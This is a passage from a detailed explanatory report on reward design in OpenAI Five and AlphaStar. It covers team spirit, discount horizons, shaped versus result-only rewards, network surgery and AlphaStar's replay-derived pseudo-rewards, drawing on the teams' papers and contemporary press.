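The only direct comparison of team spirit settings covers early training. Berner and colleagues trained agents with team spirit fixed at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 and left every other setting at its standard value. The runs lasted about a week and used an eighth as much game data per update as Rerun. They measured how much training it took each run to reach TrueSkill ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175, compared with a run at the standard team spirit of 0.3.

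Up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, the agent with team spirit 0 learned fastest. The agents at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the one at 0.5 was the quickest to reach 150 and 175. This fits the idea that heroes first need to learn individual skills and then benefit from sharing reward. The order of neighbouring settings is less certain, because four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points and the team could not repeat every experiment.

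A rating of 175 is far below the 254 of the agent that beat OG, and also below the 210 at which OpenAI raised team spirit in Rerun. The experiment supports starting low and suggests that moving to 0.5 sooner might have helped, but it provides no evidence about the later part of either schedule. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that 1.0 would be best late in training because it matches what they wanted the agents to achieve, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is that Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with team spirit at only 0.8, so full sharing wasn't necessary to reach that level. But the two runs differed in many other ways, and Rerun might have done better still at 1.0.

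Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021), in *Megaverse*, also raised team spirit from 0 to 1 while training teams of agents in simulated 3D environments. This made no difference or did harm in most of their tasks, and helped only in one where the agents stack boxes into a tower. The reward for placing a box there doubles with each level of height, and agents have to build and maintain a path to the higher levels. Sharing reward should help most in this situation, because an agent that places a low box may be preparing a much larger reward for a teammate.

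*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared individual rewards in simulated air combat with a version that added a fraction of the teammates' rewards to each agent's own. Neither was clearly better in the training data, but in evaluation the individual rewards did best and the shared ones worst. This sharing method differs slightly from OpenAI's formula because it doesn't reduce the agent's own share, so the team's total reward grows with the amount of sharing.

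Other results are more favourable to full sharing. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, notes that most researchers consider a shared team reward a weak signal and add methods for estimating each agent's contribution. Yet it cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents trained on the team reward alone matched those methods on StarCraft benchmarks. The agents shared one set of parameters and learned with PPO, as OpenAI Five did, so the setup resembles OpenAI's with team spirit at 1 from the start. The noise in a shared reward is evidently manageable in some games. But the studies compared full sharing with more elaborate ways of dividing credit, and did not test OpenAI's question of whether to begin with mostly individual rewards.

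### Randomizing team spirit

Before settling on a gradual increase, Berner and colleagues briefly tried setting team spirit for each training game to a random value from a fixed list of four. They hoped the agent would explore a wider range of styles if some games rewarded selfish play and others rewarded selfless play.

The agent could observe which of the four values applied. Otherwise, the same play would have earned different rewards in different games with nothing in the agent's input to explain the difference, and the value function would have had to predict an average across the four settings. This input also meant that a single network could in principle learn four styles of play and switch between them. OpenAI encoded the value using a table of four entries, each made up of 128 numbers learned during training.

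After a short period the team decided the randomization wasn't helping and turned it off. They published no measurements from the trial, so it is weak evidence that a longer trial would have failed. Because they couldn't easily remove parts of a trained network, they left one of the four entries permanently switched on, and its 128 numbers later turned out to affect how well the agent played.

### The Divine Rapier

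Another episode suggests that the timing of the increase in team spirit may have mattered. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and a hero from either team can pick it up. Berner and colleagues added it to the main run on 28 November 2018, five months into training, and saw no ill effects.

Rerun's agents had access to all the final items from the beginning, including the Rapier. As they started using it, their reward and TrueSkill rating fell. Berner and colleagues describe this as a negative feedback loop. When they repeated the experiment but banned the agents from buying the Rapier, the rating kept improving.

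Berner and colleagues suspect that the main run avoided the problem because its team spirit had already reached 1 when the Rapier was introduced. In Rerun, the item was introduced earlier in the schedule, when each hero's reward still depended partly on what that hero earned. A hero who drops the Rapier loses much of its ability to earn reward, and whoever picks up the item gains that ability. They propose that these sudden transfers made rewards more variable, so the agent could not learn a reliable value function.

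With team spirit at 1, a transfer of the Rapier between teammates should cause less variation in reward, because all five heroes receive the same reward whichever of them holds it. But full sharing doesn't help when an enemy picks it up, because one team becomes weaker and the other stronger, which changes each team's average reward. So even if the hypothesis is right, a team spirit of 1 would remove only part of the variation.

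The ban is good evidence that the Rapier caused the decline, but it doesn't test the role of team spirit. The main run differed in at least two other ways that could explain why it had no trouble. Its agents had trained for five months before they encountered the item, and more skilled agents may lose it less often or use it better. OpenAI also tried, where possible, to introduce new features gradually, starting with a small share of training games, whereas Rerun included the Rapier from the start. Separating these explanations would require introducing the Rapier to equally skilled agents at different levels of team spirit, and Berner and colleagues report no such experiment.

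## Was OpenAI Five's shaped reward phased out in favour of winning?

As far as OpenAI's publications show, the shaped reward was not phased out. Designers who worry that shaping terms will distort play can fade them out once the agent has learned the basics, so that it finishes training on the win condition alone. Berner and colleagues describe only minor tweaks to the shaping weights and no schedule for reducing them to zero. Training apparently still rewarded gold, towers and health when the agent beat OG.

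Two other settings changed during the main run in ways that favoured winning. Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1, and the horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds. The shaping rewards also shrank relative to the reward for winning during each game, but this reset when the next game began.

A Reddit Q&A session in April 2019, shortly after the match against OG, supports this reading. A player asked whether it would be better to train with only +1 for winning and −1 for losing. An OpenAI team member posting as nadipity replied that the team had tried this in the one-on-one game with some success, but "haven't attempted it with 5v5".

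Researchers at OpenAI had already phased out shaping in a different project. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies with two or four legs to compete at tasks such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The reward at step t was

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R,

where sₜ is a shaped reward for basics such as standing up and moving forward, and R is the reward for the result, which is zero until the last step. The factor αₜ fell steadily to zero, and in a typical run the shaped reward was active for only the first 10–15% of training. Two of the researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, also set the research direction of the Dota project, so the team knew about the technique. Berner and colleagues don't explain why they didn't use it. One likely reason is the length of a Dota 2 game: without intermediate rewards, training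 would again have to judge a decision in the opening by a result some 40 minutes later.

### How a longer horizon favours winning

A reward that arrives after a delay of t has a weight of about e^(−t/H), where H is the horizon. Lengthening the horizon increases the weight of every future reward, but the increase is proportionally larger for more distant rewards, and the reward for winning is usually the most distant.

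Suppose a team is 20 minutes into a game it will win 20 minutes later, and until then each of its heroes gains 100 gold a minute more than the opponents do. The table gives the present value of the win and of the extra gold to one of these heroes, allowing for the way gold rewards shrink during the game.

| Horizon | Weight of a win 20 minutes away | Value of the win | Value of the extra gold |
|---|---|---|---|
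| 60 seconds | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.21 |
| 180 seconds | 0.13% | 0.006 | 0.56 |
| 360 seconds | 3.6% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 840 seconds | 24% | 1.20 | 1.61 |

At a horizon of 180 seconds, the extra gold is worth about 90 times as much as the win. At 840 seconds, it is worth only about a third more than the win. The shaping weights are the same in both cases, so the longer horizon partly phases out their influence. But even at 840 seconds, the gold in this example outweighs the win until the game is closer to its end.

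A longer horizon also changes the relative influence of the shaping terms, because taking a tower can require several minutes of preparation, whereas a last hit is rewarded immediately. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) give the agent's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to the final horizon of 840 seconds. They explain that such a high value favours destroying towers and winning over short-term gains from kills and farming (collecting gold from creeps).

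OpenAI had also lengthened the horizon in an earlier run. In June 2018 it reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it described as changing the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. It is about 69% of the horizon, so the horizon rose from roughly 67 to 444 seconds. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI Five used, was half a second. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long horizons to require new methods that explicitly divide a task into subtasks.

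A win 20 minutes away can affect training even though the training program received each game in 34-second segments, most of which contain no result. At the end of each segment, the value function's prediction stands in for all the reward still to come. Once the value function has learned that a certain position usually leads to a win, segments ending in that position count as good, and it then learns to value the positions where those segments started. Repeating this carries the value of the win back through the game one segment at a time. Each 34-second step multiplies that value by 0.83 at a horizon of 180 seconds and by 0.96 at 840 seconds. Over the 35 steps in 20 minutes, this gives the 0.13% and 24% in the table.

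Errors in the value function travel back in the same way, which is a reason to use a short horizon early in training, when the value function's predictions are still poor. Berner and colleagues tested long horizons on a trained agent for a related reason. They expected highly skilled agents, but not beginners, to plan for the long term.

### Testing the horizon on a trained agent

For that test, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and trained several copies of it further, each with a different horizon. One copy stayed at 180 seconds to show how much extra training alone would improve the agent. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent.

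Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest the team tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains diminished towards the top of that range. Berner and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm could assign credit accurately over many minutes. These results are much better evidence than the main run, where many other things changed while the horizon rose.

The experiment doesn't show why the longer horizons helped. They gave more weight to the win, but also to later gold, towers and kills, and an agent that plans further ahead for gold might win more games for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to vary the weight of the win while keeping the horizon fixed, and they report no such test.

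### Training on the result alone

OpenAI's first experiment without shaping was in the one-on-one game. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than usual. Its progress also stalled for a while in the middle, where the learning curves were normally smooth. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-on-one program. (These ratings are for a different game and aren't comparable with those for OpenAI Five.)

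Judging by nadipity's answer, Berner and colleagues apparently ran the small five-on-five experiment after the match against OG, so it can't have influenced the design of OpenAI Five. They trained one agent on the result alone, with a one-hour horizon, and it reached a rating of 155. They compared it with an agent that had the usual shaped reward, a horizon of 180 seconds and otherwise identical settings. The longer horizon was necessary for a fair trial. In the first minute of a 45-minute game, it gives a win at the end about 47% of its full weight, whereas a 180-second horizon would give it almost none.

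This agent consistently beat a hand-coded program that can beat beginners but not amateurs, so the agent had learned much more than how to move and attack. Its openings seemed weak, which may be because the value of early moves is harder to learn. The value function can learn quite early in training that a team about to destroy the ancient will probably win, but a well-placed hero in the first minutes changes the odds only slightly, and detecting that difference takes a great many games.

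The experiment shows that shaping wasn't necessary for learning to play Dota 2 competently, but that it saved a lot of training, at least early on. The difference was large compared with the variation of about two points between identical small runs. It is hard to say how much of this would hold for a run as large as OpenAI Five's. The team's standard small experiments used about 123,000 time steps of play for each update of the network, while the main run used up to 3.1 million. Averaging over more play reduces noise, and a reward for the result alone is especially noisy, so the larger scale might have narrowed the gap. The agent rewarded only for the result might instead have stopped improving at a level that the shaped agent could pass. The experiment can't show which would have happened, because the run ended so far below OpenAI Five's rating.

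Training an agent without a shaped reward from the start also doesn't test phasing the reward out. Such an agent must learn everything from wins and losses. If the shaped reward is removed late in training, the agent has already learned to farm, fight and take towers, and only has to adjust its priorities.

*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) directly tests this in another game, where one policy controls many units and owning more cities is the key to winning. Training had three phases. The first gave frequent rewards for basic skills, the second gave a scaled reward based on the number of cities, and the third gave a reward only for winning or losing. An agent trained on the third reward from the start won almost no games. With the first reward alone, the win rate levelled off at about 50%. Adding the second phase raised it to 85%, and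 adding the third raised it above 90%.

In that game, an agent that kept its original shaped reward stopped well short of what it could achieve. Most of the improvement came from switching to a reward that was more closely tied to winning but still graded. The final switch to a reward based only on the result added about five percentage points. OpenAI Five's reward already included large terms for winning and for destroying buildings, so it is probably closer to the second phase than to the first. If so, phasing out the remaining shaping might have brought a modest gain, but the two games are too different to estimate its size from these numbers.

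### Changing a ten-month run as it went along

The main run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. Restarting it for every change would have been impractical, so the engineers changed the agent while it was still training. For a setting such as the horizon, this is simple in principle, because the neural network keeps the same shape. The engineers usually changed such settings linearly over one to three days. A sudden change would have made all the value function's predictions wrong at once, since it had learned to predict returns under the old horizon. Removing the shaping weights suddenly would have caused the same problem, but the engineers could have phased them out gradually too.

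To change the network itself, the team used a method they called surgery. They aimed to build a new network that at first behaved just like the old one, and then to continue training it. Suppose one unit computes 0.5a + 0.2b from two observations, and the engineers want to add a third, c. They give c a weight of zero, so the unit computes 0.5a + 0.2b + 0c and its output is the same as before, whatever c is. If c turns out to be useful, training moves its weight away from zero.

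Adding units inside the network works similarly. Each new unit gets random input weights, so that the new units differ from one another, and zero output weights, so that none of them affects play yet. This wasn't possible when the engineers doubled the size of the network's memory in August 2018, because the memory feeds back into itself, so they used the largest random weights that didn't noticeably lower the agent's rating. After surgery they also ran the system for several hours without letting the network learn, while the statistics the training algorithm relies on settled.

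OpenAI (2018) gave an early example after the program beat a team of strong players that August. Heroes can place wards, which reveal part of the map, and one part of the network chose both where to place wards and where to move. The agent often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking. The engineers copied that part, assigned one copy to each task, and let the copies diverge during training. In *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) later automated the choice of which weights to carry over. When they added 12 new observations for each hero, their method preserved 98.68% of the trained parameters.

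New abilities could cause trouble even when the surgery worked. Buyback lets a player spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately, and a script originally decided when to use it. When the engineers handed the decision to the network all at once, it used buyback badly, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. The engineers introduced new features gradually to prevent this, and if the agent's rating still fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

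Berner and colleagues performed more than twenty surgeries. They roughly estimated that retraining from scratch after each one would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though they would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also caused problems. Some operations failed without an error message, and the agent began to behave strangely after a restart. Because the engineers tested new settings on the one large run, they usually had no unchanged copy for comparison. Before the agent's matches at The International in August 2018, they changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, so frantically that the team began to call this kind of search "designing skyscrapers". The horizon schedule came from the same trial and error, so its final value of 840 seconds has not been shown to be the best one.

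### Rerun

OpenAI trained an agent called Rerun from scratch on the finished system in about two months. Its network updates used 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 20% of the 770 that OpenAI Five had used by the time it played OG. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day.) By the end of training, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

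It got there before the engineers had finished moving its settings:

| Setting | OpenAI Five | Rerun, as trained | Rerun, planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 to 360 seconds | 840 seconds |
| Team spirit | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Shaping terms | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A horizon of 840 seconds, like full team spirit, was therefore not necessary for play at the level that beat the world champions. Berner and colleagues conclude that the increase from 360 to 840 seconds was "ultimately not important", consistent with the diminishing gains in their horizon experiment. With a 360-second horizon, a win 20 minutes away has 3.6% of its full weight, so the shaping terms provided most of Rerun's guidance until late in each game.

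Rerun's higher skill doesn't prove that its settings were better, because it also trained with the final versions of the game and network from its first day, while OpenAI Five had carried its parameters through ten months of changes. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was trained from scratch, so the repeated changes may have held OpenAI Five back more than its horizon or team spirit did. They stopped Rerun because it had passed its target, and they believed it would have kept improving, partly because the horizon had not yet reached its planned value.

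More computation also explains much of the progress that might otherwise seem to come from a change of reward. OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International in August 2018. The version that played OG eight months later beat that earlier version 99.9% of the time. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training.

Neither run shows how strong an agent would have become if OpenAI had removed the shaping terms at the end. The team could have tested this by continuing to train two copies of Rerun with a long horizon, one on the shaped reward and the other on the game's result alone. It had tested the horizon in a similar way. Berner and colleagues report no such experiment, and they list the tradeoffs of sparse rewards as a subject for future work.

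## What side effects did OpenAI Five's shaped reward have?

OpenAI never trained a full-strength agent on wins alone, so there is no comparable agent without the shaped reward. Berner and colleagues measured the effects of two changes that bear on side effects. They switched off a penalty they had added to correct a bad habit, and they separately changed 128 leftover numbers in the trained network. The rest of the evidence comes from people who watched the agent or played against it.

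### Five heroes in one lane

At one point, the engineers noticed that all five heroes tended to gather in one lane and fight any opponent who came along. This earned more reward in the short term but less over a whole game, because the team missed the gold and experience in the other two lanes.

The habit came more from a failure of exploration than from a conflict between the reward and winning. The engineers said that spreading out would have earned more shaped reward in the long run. But a hero that leaves the group before it can survive alone will probably die and earn less, so training pushes it back to the group. Similarly, AlphaStar would use its first air units clumsily, and training would push it back to ground units. A short horizon probably made the problem worse, since the harm from abandoning two lanes builds up over many minutes.

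The engineers responded with lane assignments. According to OpenAI's June 2018 description, published shortly before the main run began, the training program assigned each hero a random subset of lanes at the start of a game. Until a randomly chosen time, it penalized the hero for leaving those lanes. The published penalty is 0.15 per second. At the start of a game, each second's penalty cancels the reward for 25 gold, and a full minute in the wrong lane adds up to a penalty of 9, nearly twice the reward for winning.

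Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the assignments, found little benefit, and concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary. It could still have helped when they introduced it, because the system changed a great deal afterwards. One purpose of randomizing the training games was to prepare the agent for humans, who play differently. The comparison may have missed this benefit, because the team rated its agents mainly against earlier versions of OpenAI Five.

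A fix like this is hard to judge during a long run, because a habit that fades after the engineers add a penalty might have faded anyway with more training, as creep blocking did. In nadipity's Reddit Q&A, a colleague posting as suchenzang said the team had made many decisions without being sure that they helped the agent learn, and hoped to examine each one. Until someone does, a reward term that no longer helps keeps influencing what the agent practises.

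### The 128 leftover numbers

While debugging a failed surgery, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero improved the agent, which then won about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. These parameters were the fixed input left over from the brief trial of randomized team spirit.

A 55% win rate corresponds to only about 1.2 points on OpenAI's TrueSkill scale. Surprisingly, the shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had not produced the improvement. The training algorithm makes small changes to the network to raise the shaped reward. If moving these numbers towards zero wins more games but earns no more reward, the algorithm does not push them that way.

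The shaped reward includes a term for winning, so it should have risen slightly. Each hero gets 5 for a win and −5 for a loss. These average to zero at a 50% win rate, and at 55% they average

0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5

per game. That is as much as a hero earns from 83 gold at the start of a game or about 300 gold at minute 25. Discounting shrinks it further during training. From the first minute of a 45-minute game, with a horizon of 840 seconds, it is worth about 0.02.

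The modified agent may therefore have given up a little gold or health for its extra wins, in which case the shaping terms worked directly against the improvement. Or its total reward may have risen too little to notice among the other variation. Berner and colleagues give no reward figures, so we can't tell which happened. In both cases, two nearly identical agents earned about the same shaped reward, but one won more often. This is direct evidence of a gap between the shaped reward and winning, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the agent's style.

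Nobody has explained why zero was a better value. The layer that receives these numbers multiplies its inputs by weights and then adds a set of constants. Because the 128 inputs never vary, their contribution is also constant, and training could have had the same effect by adjusting the layer's existing constants. Zero should therefore have no special significance. The team also tried moving the numbers in random directions, and the agent got worse every time, as expected of a trained network. Berner and colleagues don't report how the modified agent's play differed, so the finding doesn't identify which reward terms were responsible.

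### Early fights and quick wins

Berner and colleagues say that the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style of play, but that this style is hard to analyse rigorously. Early in training, the agent favoured large group fights over gathering resources for later. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early lead, but if its opponents avoided fighting, it fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes.

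Its matches against strong human teams, with lengths rounded to the minute, show a similar pattern in August 2018:

| Date | Opponents | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | Won in 22 and 25, lost in 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Won in 17, lost in 49 and 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | Lost in 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese professionals | Lost in 46 |
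| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won in 49, 48 and 32 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | Won in 24, 25, 28 and 26 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | Won in 17, 32 and 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Won in 38 and 21 |

The August pattern is partly an artefact, because the humans surrendered in all three games they lost that month, which made those games shorter. By October the agent could also win games that lasted nearly 50 minutes.

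The reward gave the agent some reason to fight as a group, since kills and towers both raise the reward of every hero on the team. But OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the high-pressure style to a simplified rule. Until mid-August, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items, so a wounded hero could keep attacking when it would normally have to retreat. OpenAI switched to the standard single courier only days before the matches at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. According to a Reddit thread from the day of the first match, Mike Cook, an AI games researcher who commented on it live, thought the agent had become less aggressive. If he was right, the couriers were at least part of the cause of the earlier style.

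Self-play may also have affected the agent's style. In nadipity's session, a team member posting as FakePsyho said that the agent coordinates team fights so well that its five-hero attacks are more dangerous than humans'. According to FakePsyho, it trained only against itself, so its opponents could defend equally well, and it greatly undervalued such attacks against humans. This would mean that self-play made the agent group up less than it should have against human players.

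### Habits of the final agent

The final agent used consumable items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than humans, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. The reward function had no penalty for leaving an ability unavailable, so the agent had to learn from later events when it was worth waiting. For consumables, scripted buying is at least as likely a cause, because for much of the game a script bought a replacement whenever a hero used one up. nadipity also said that heroes often used an unwanted item immediately, especially when they had no free slot.

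Other habits are the opposite of what the reward weights would suggest. The health curve takes away the most reward for losing the last few points of health, which should encourage caution, but the agent was more willing than humans to attack with a badly wounded hero when the risk was worth taking. It also moved heroes between lanes much more often than human teams do. FakePsyho noted that moving around the map early in the game immediately loses reward, and was surprised that the agent learned to do it so easily. Training with random lane assignments may have helped, but nobody tested this.

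### The losses of August 2018

At The International, OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Cook told The Verge, in *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018), that the agents took a kill whenever they saw one, even when humans would have expected them to retreat and regroup. They had more trouble with slow plans. In the second game, four of the human players kept the agents busy while the fifth gathered resources, and the agents did little to stop the fifth player until that player's hero was too strong.

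The clearest case of a reward that may have distorted play is the one for the Aegis, an item dropped by the neutral monster Roshan. In the first game, Cook saw the agents go for Roshan twice, even when it meant losing part of their base. In the second, they lost two towers while fighting Roshan, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018). Under the published weights, the Aegis is worth 5 to each hero, a tier-2 tower 3 and a tier-3 tower 4.5. Trading either tower for the Aegis would therefore earn a net reward at any point in the game, whether or not it helped the team win.

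OpenAI hasn't published the weight it used for the Aegis that August, and there are other possible explanations. It had also randomized Roshan's health in training, sometimes making the monster very easy to kill, so that the agents would learn to approach it. This may have led them to approach it too often.

OpenAI's engineers suspected that the shaping was distracting the agent. Filip Wolski told The Register that after the first loss they lowered the intermediate rewards, such as those for kills and gold, hoping the agent would "focus more on winning the game compared to other tasks". The agent lost again the next day, but the loss is almost no evidence about whether lowering the rewards was a good idea, because there was so little time for training and no unchanged copy for comparison. The cut doesn't seem to have lasted, since the 2019 weights for gold and kills match those of June 2018.

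The score suggests a simpler explanation for the losses, which is that the agents lacked skill. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) noted that the agents typically kept pace on kills but rarely on gold, even though the reward directly encouraged them to collect it. If the gold reward had distracted them from winning, they should at least have been ahead on gold. OpenAI concluded that the agent needed more training and bug fixes, and didn't blame the switch to a single courier.

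In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also argued against reading too much into odd behaviour, in this case an agent that kept using its most powerful ability at the wrong time. An earlier one-on-one program had kept its strange habits even after it began beating a semi-professional player who considered them its weakness. Brockman inferred that the habits didn't matter, because training would otherwise have removed them. The 128 leftover numbers show the flaw in that inference, since training removes a habit only if it lowers the shaped reward, and a habit that loses games without lowering that reward can survive.

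### The win against OG

By April 2019, the agent played in a more balanced style: it gathered resources when it was behind and applied pressure when it was ahead. In LiquidDota's *Jerax*, OG's JerAx thought the agent was strongest between minutes 5 and 15, when it moved around the map well and took towers while stopping OG from doing what it wanted. He added that humans don't care that much about towers, which fits the large weights OpenAI gave towers in the reward. He also praised the agents for dividing resources so that every hero had its items, whereas Berner and colleagues saw the agent concentrate resources in its strongest heroes. The agent may have concentrated resources more than before but still less than human teams do, or the observers may have noticed different things.

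In the first game, the agents paid to revive dead heroes unusually early. Brockman said the agent favoured short-term gains, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* (2019). The reward function may have encouraged the early buybacks, because spending gold doesn't reduce the reward and the hero returns sooner to earn more. But OpenAI Five won the game, and Irpan (2019), a blogger who followed the project, couldn't tell whether early buybacks were a good tactic that humans had overlooked or odd play.

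OG's N0tail thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, which teams gain partly by placing wards. The reward had no term for placing wards or seeing more of the map, so the agent had to learn their value from what happened afterwards. But a script bought the wards, and suchenzang theorized that heroes sometimes dropped several in one place just to make room for better items. FakePsyho listed warding among the skills that were unexpectedly hard to learn, and couldn't rule out a bug.

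N0tail expected OG to win very reliably if it could play 50 games against the agent. OpenAI didn't arrange that, but it opened the agent to the public for four days that month. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its wins include 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, and without those it still won 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

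## How did AlphaStar turn human games into reward?

DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar mainly for the result of the match. It also gave the agent pseudo-rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game, but nothing for gathering resources, killing units or destroying buildings. Recordings of people playing therefore provided much of the guidance that OpenAI Five got from its reward table, in which OpenAI's engineers set the reward for things like a tower or a unit of gold.

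### The reward for the result

Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar an undiscounted reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so its value function predicts the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A position that AlphaStar wins 60% of the time and loses 40% of the time has a value of 0.2. If an action raises the chance of winning to 70%, the value rises to 0.4. A second base raises the value only if the value function has learned that players with a second base win more often.

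During training, the value function also received the opponent's observations. A StarCraft player can't see most of the opponent's army, so a value function with the same view would often be wrong about who was ahead, and its errors would add noise to the estimate of how good each action was. The policy never received this information, and the finished agent plays without a value function.

The team also added a training rule called the upgoing policy update, or UPGO. When rewards come only at the end of a game, one late blunder makes all the good decisions before it look bad, and UPGO addresses this problem. Suppose the predicted value at five successive points in a game is 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.6, where a blunder causes the last drop, and the agent then loses. The return is −1, so the first action looks one point worse than predicted. UPGO follows the game forward only while the agent's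 next action is at least as good as expected. Here it stops just before the blunder and uses the prediction at that point, 0.5, so the first action counts as 0.5 better than predicted. AlphaStar's training combined this rule with a more conventional update.

These methods help only if the agent sometimes plays well enough for good decisions to stand out, and random exploration would almost never find a long strategy such as the switch to air units. In the thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020), one of the program's lead developers, gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can become invisible to raid opponents with weak air defences. A player has to build it, scout those defences, research cloaking and withdraw the aircraft at the right moments. According to Choi, leaving out any one step is worse than not trying the strategy.

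AlphaStar avoided this search by first learning to imitate people. Its training data was 971,000 recorded games, called replays, by players in the top 22%. At each moment of a replay, the network received what the player could observe and gave a probability for each possible action, and training raised the probability of the action the player took. The team trained one network for each of the game's three races, then trained each network further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting program could build every unit in the game. When both sides played the Protoss race, it beat the Elite bot, the strongest standard computer opponent the team used, 96% of the time.

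An agent that has first learned to imitate human games can learn from wins and losses. It finishes its games, and its random variations are mostly things a person might try, so some of them change the result. Agents that skipped the imitation stage remained far weaker in the team's tests.

### Individual objectives in the January 2019 version

Imitation gives an agent many strategies to start with, but training on results alone tends to discard those the agent can't yet play well. DeepMind first addressed this by giving different agents different goals. That version of AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private matches in December 2018.

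DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post announcing these results, explains that each agent in the league had its own learning objective. This determined which opponents the agent was trying to defeat, and could also include "additional internal motivations" that influenced its style of play. For example, DeepMind might train one agent to defeat a single rival, and another to defeat many rivals while producing extra units of a certain type.

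Rewarding an agent for building more of one unit is ordinary shaping, with the usual risk that the agent keeps building the unit when it no longer helps to win. The risk is smaller in a league, because an agent that builds too many of one unit can still be useful by making the others learn to beat it, and it doesn't have to play against humans. DeepMind chose the agents for the professional matches from the mixture of competitors that was hardest to exploit, so an agent whose objective had made it easy to beat was unlikely to be chosen.

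How DeepMind set the objectives is less clear. The January post adds only that they "are adapted during training" and that the changes could make the league more difficult while preserving its diversity. It doesn't give amounts, list the units that earned extra reward, or say whether engineers or an algorithm made the choices.

An algorithm could plausibly have made these choices. Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) lists population-based training among the methods DeepMind had disclosed, but describes most of the details as vague. In population-based training, many agents learn at once, and the program copies the more successful ones and varies their settings. DeepMind had already used it to evolve the pseudo-rewards of agents that played capture the flag in Quake III. But when DeepMind (2019) announced the final version of AlphaStar that October, it listed full automation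 of the league among the changes, which suggests that engineers had made some decisions by hand in the earlier version.

The paper on the final version doesn't mention individual objectives of this kind. Instead, main exploiters train to beat the current main agents, which are the ones DeepMind intended to play against humans. League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind now pushed agents towards particular units and buildings with the strategy statistic z, so the choice of what to build came from human games.

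### From a replay to a strategy statistic

Before a training game, the program draws a human replay at random. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) says the replay has to match the coming game in race and map. Liu's critique draws on a small-scale reimplementation of AlphaStar, based on DeepMind's paper and pseudocode and described in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021).

The program then summarizes the replay as z, which has two parts. The build order lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The second part, which Vinyals and colleagues call the cumulative statistics, records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any time during the game. z leaves out almost all of the thousands of actions in a game, and it doesn't record where the player attacked, how the player controlled the army or who won.

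The policy receives z as an input. Choi suggests treating it as an extra part of the first observation, so it is in effect an instruction given to the agent before the game starts. AlphaStar learned to respond to z in the imitation stage, when the network usually received the z of the game it was imitating. A network trained on many replays with early aircraft in z will tend to build early aircraft when given a similar z. Reinforcement learning then had to preserve and improve this response rather than create it from scratch.

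Finally, the program compares what the agent built with z and turns the difference into a reward. DeepMind's engineers chose openings and types of unit as the features of a strategy worth copying, a choice that Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge "required domain knowledge". The engineers didn't have to decide whether aircraft should earn a larger bonus than ground units. Choi contrasts AlphaStar with OpenAI Five, which used "hand-crafted intermediate rewards". The contrast is fair for AlphaStar's targets, which came from human games, but its pseudo-rewards are also intermediate rewards, and people designed the calculation.

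### Measuring how closely the agent followed the replay

For the build order, AlphaStar used edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-item insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another.

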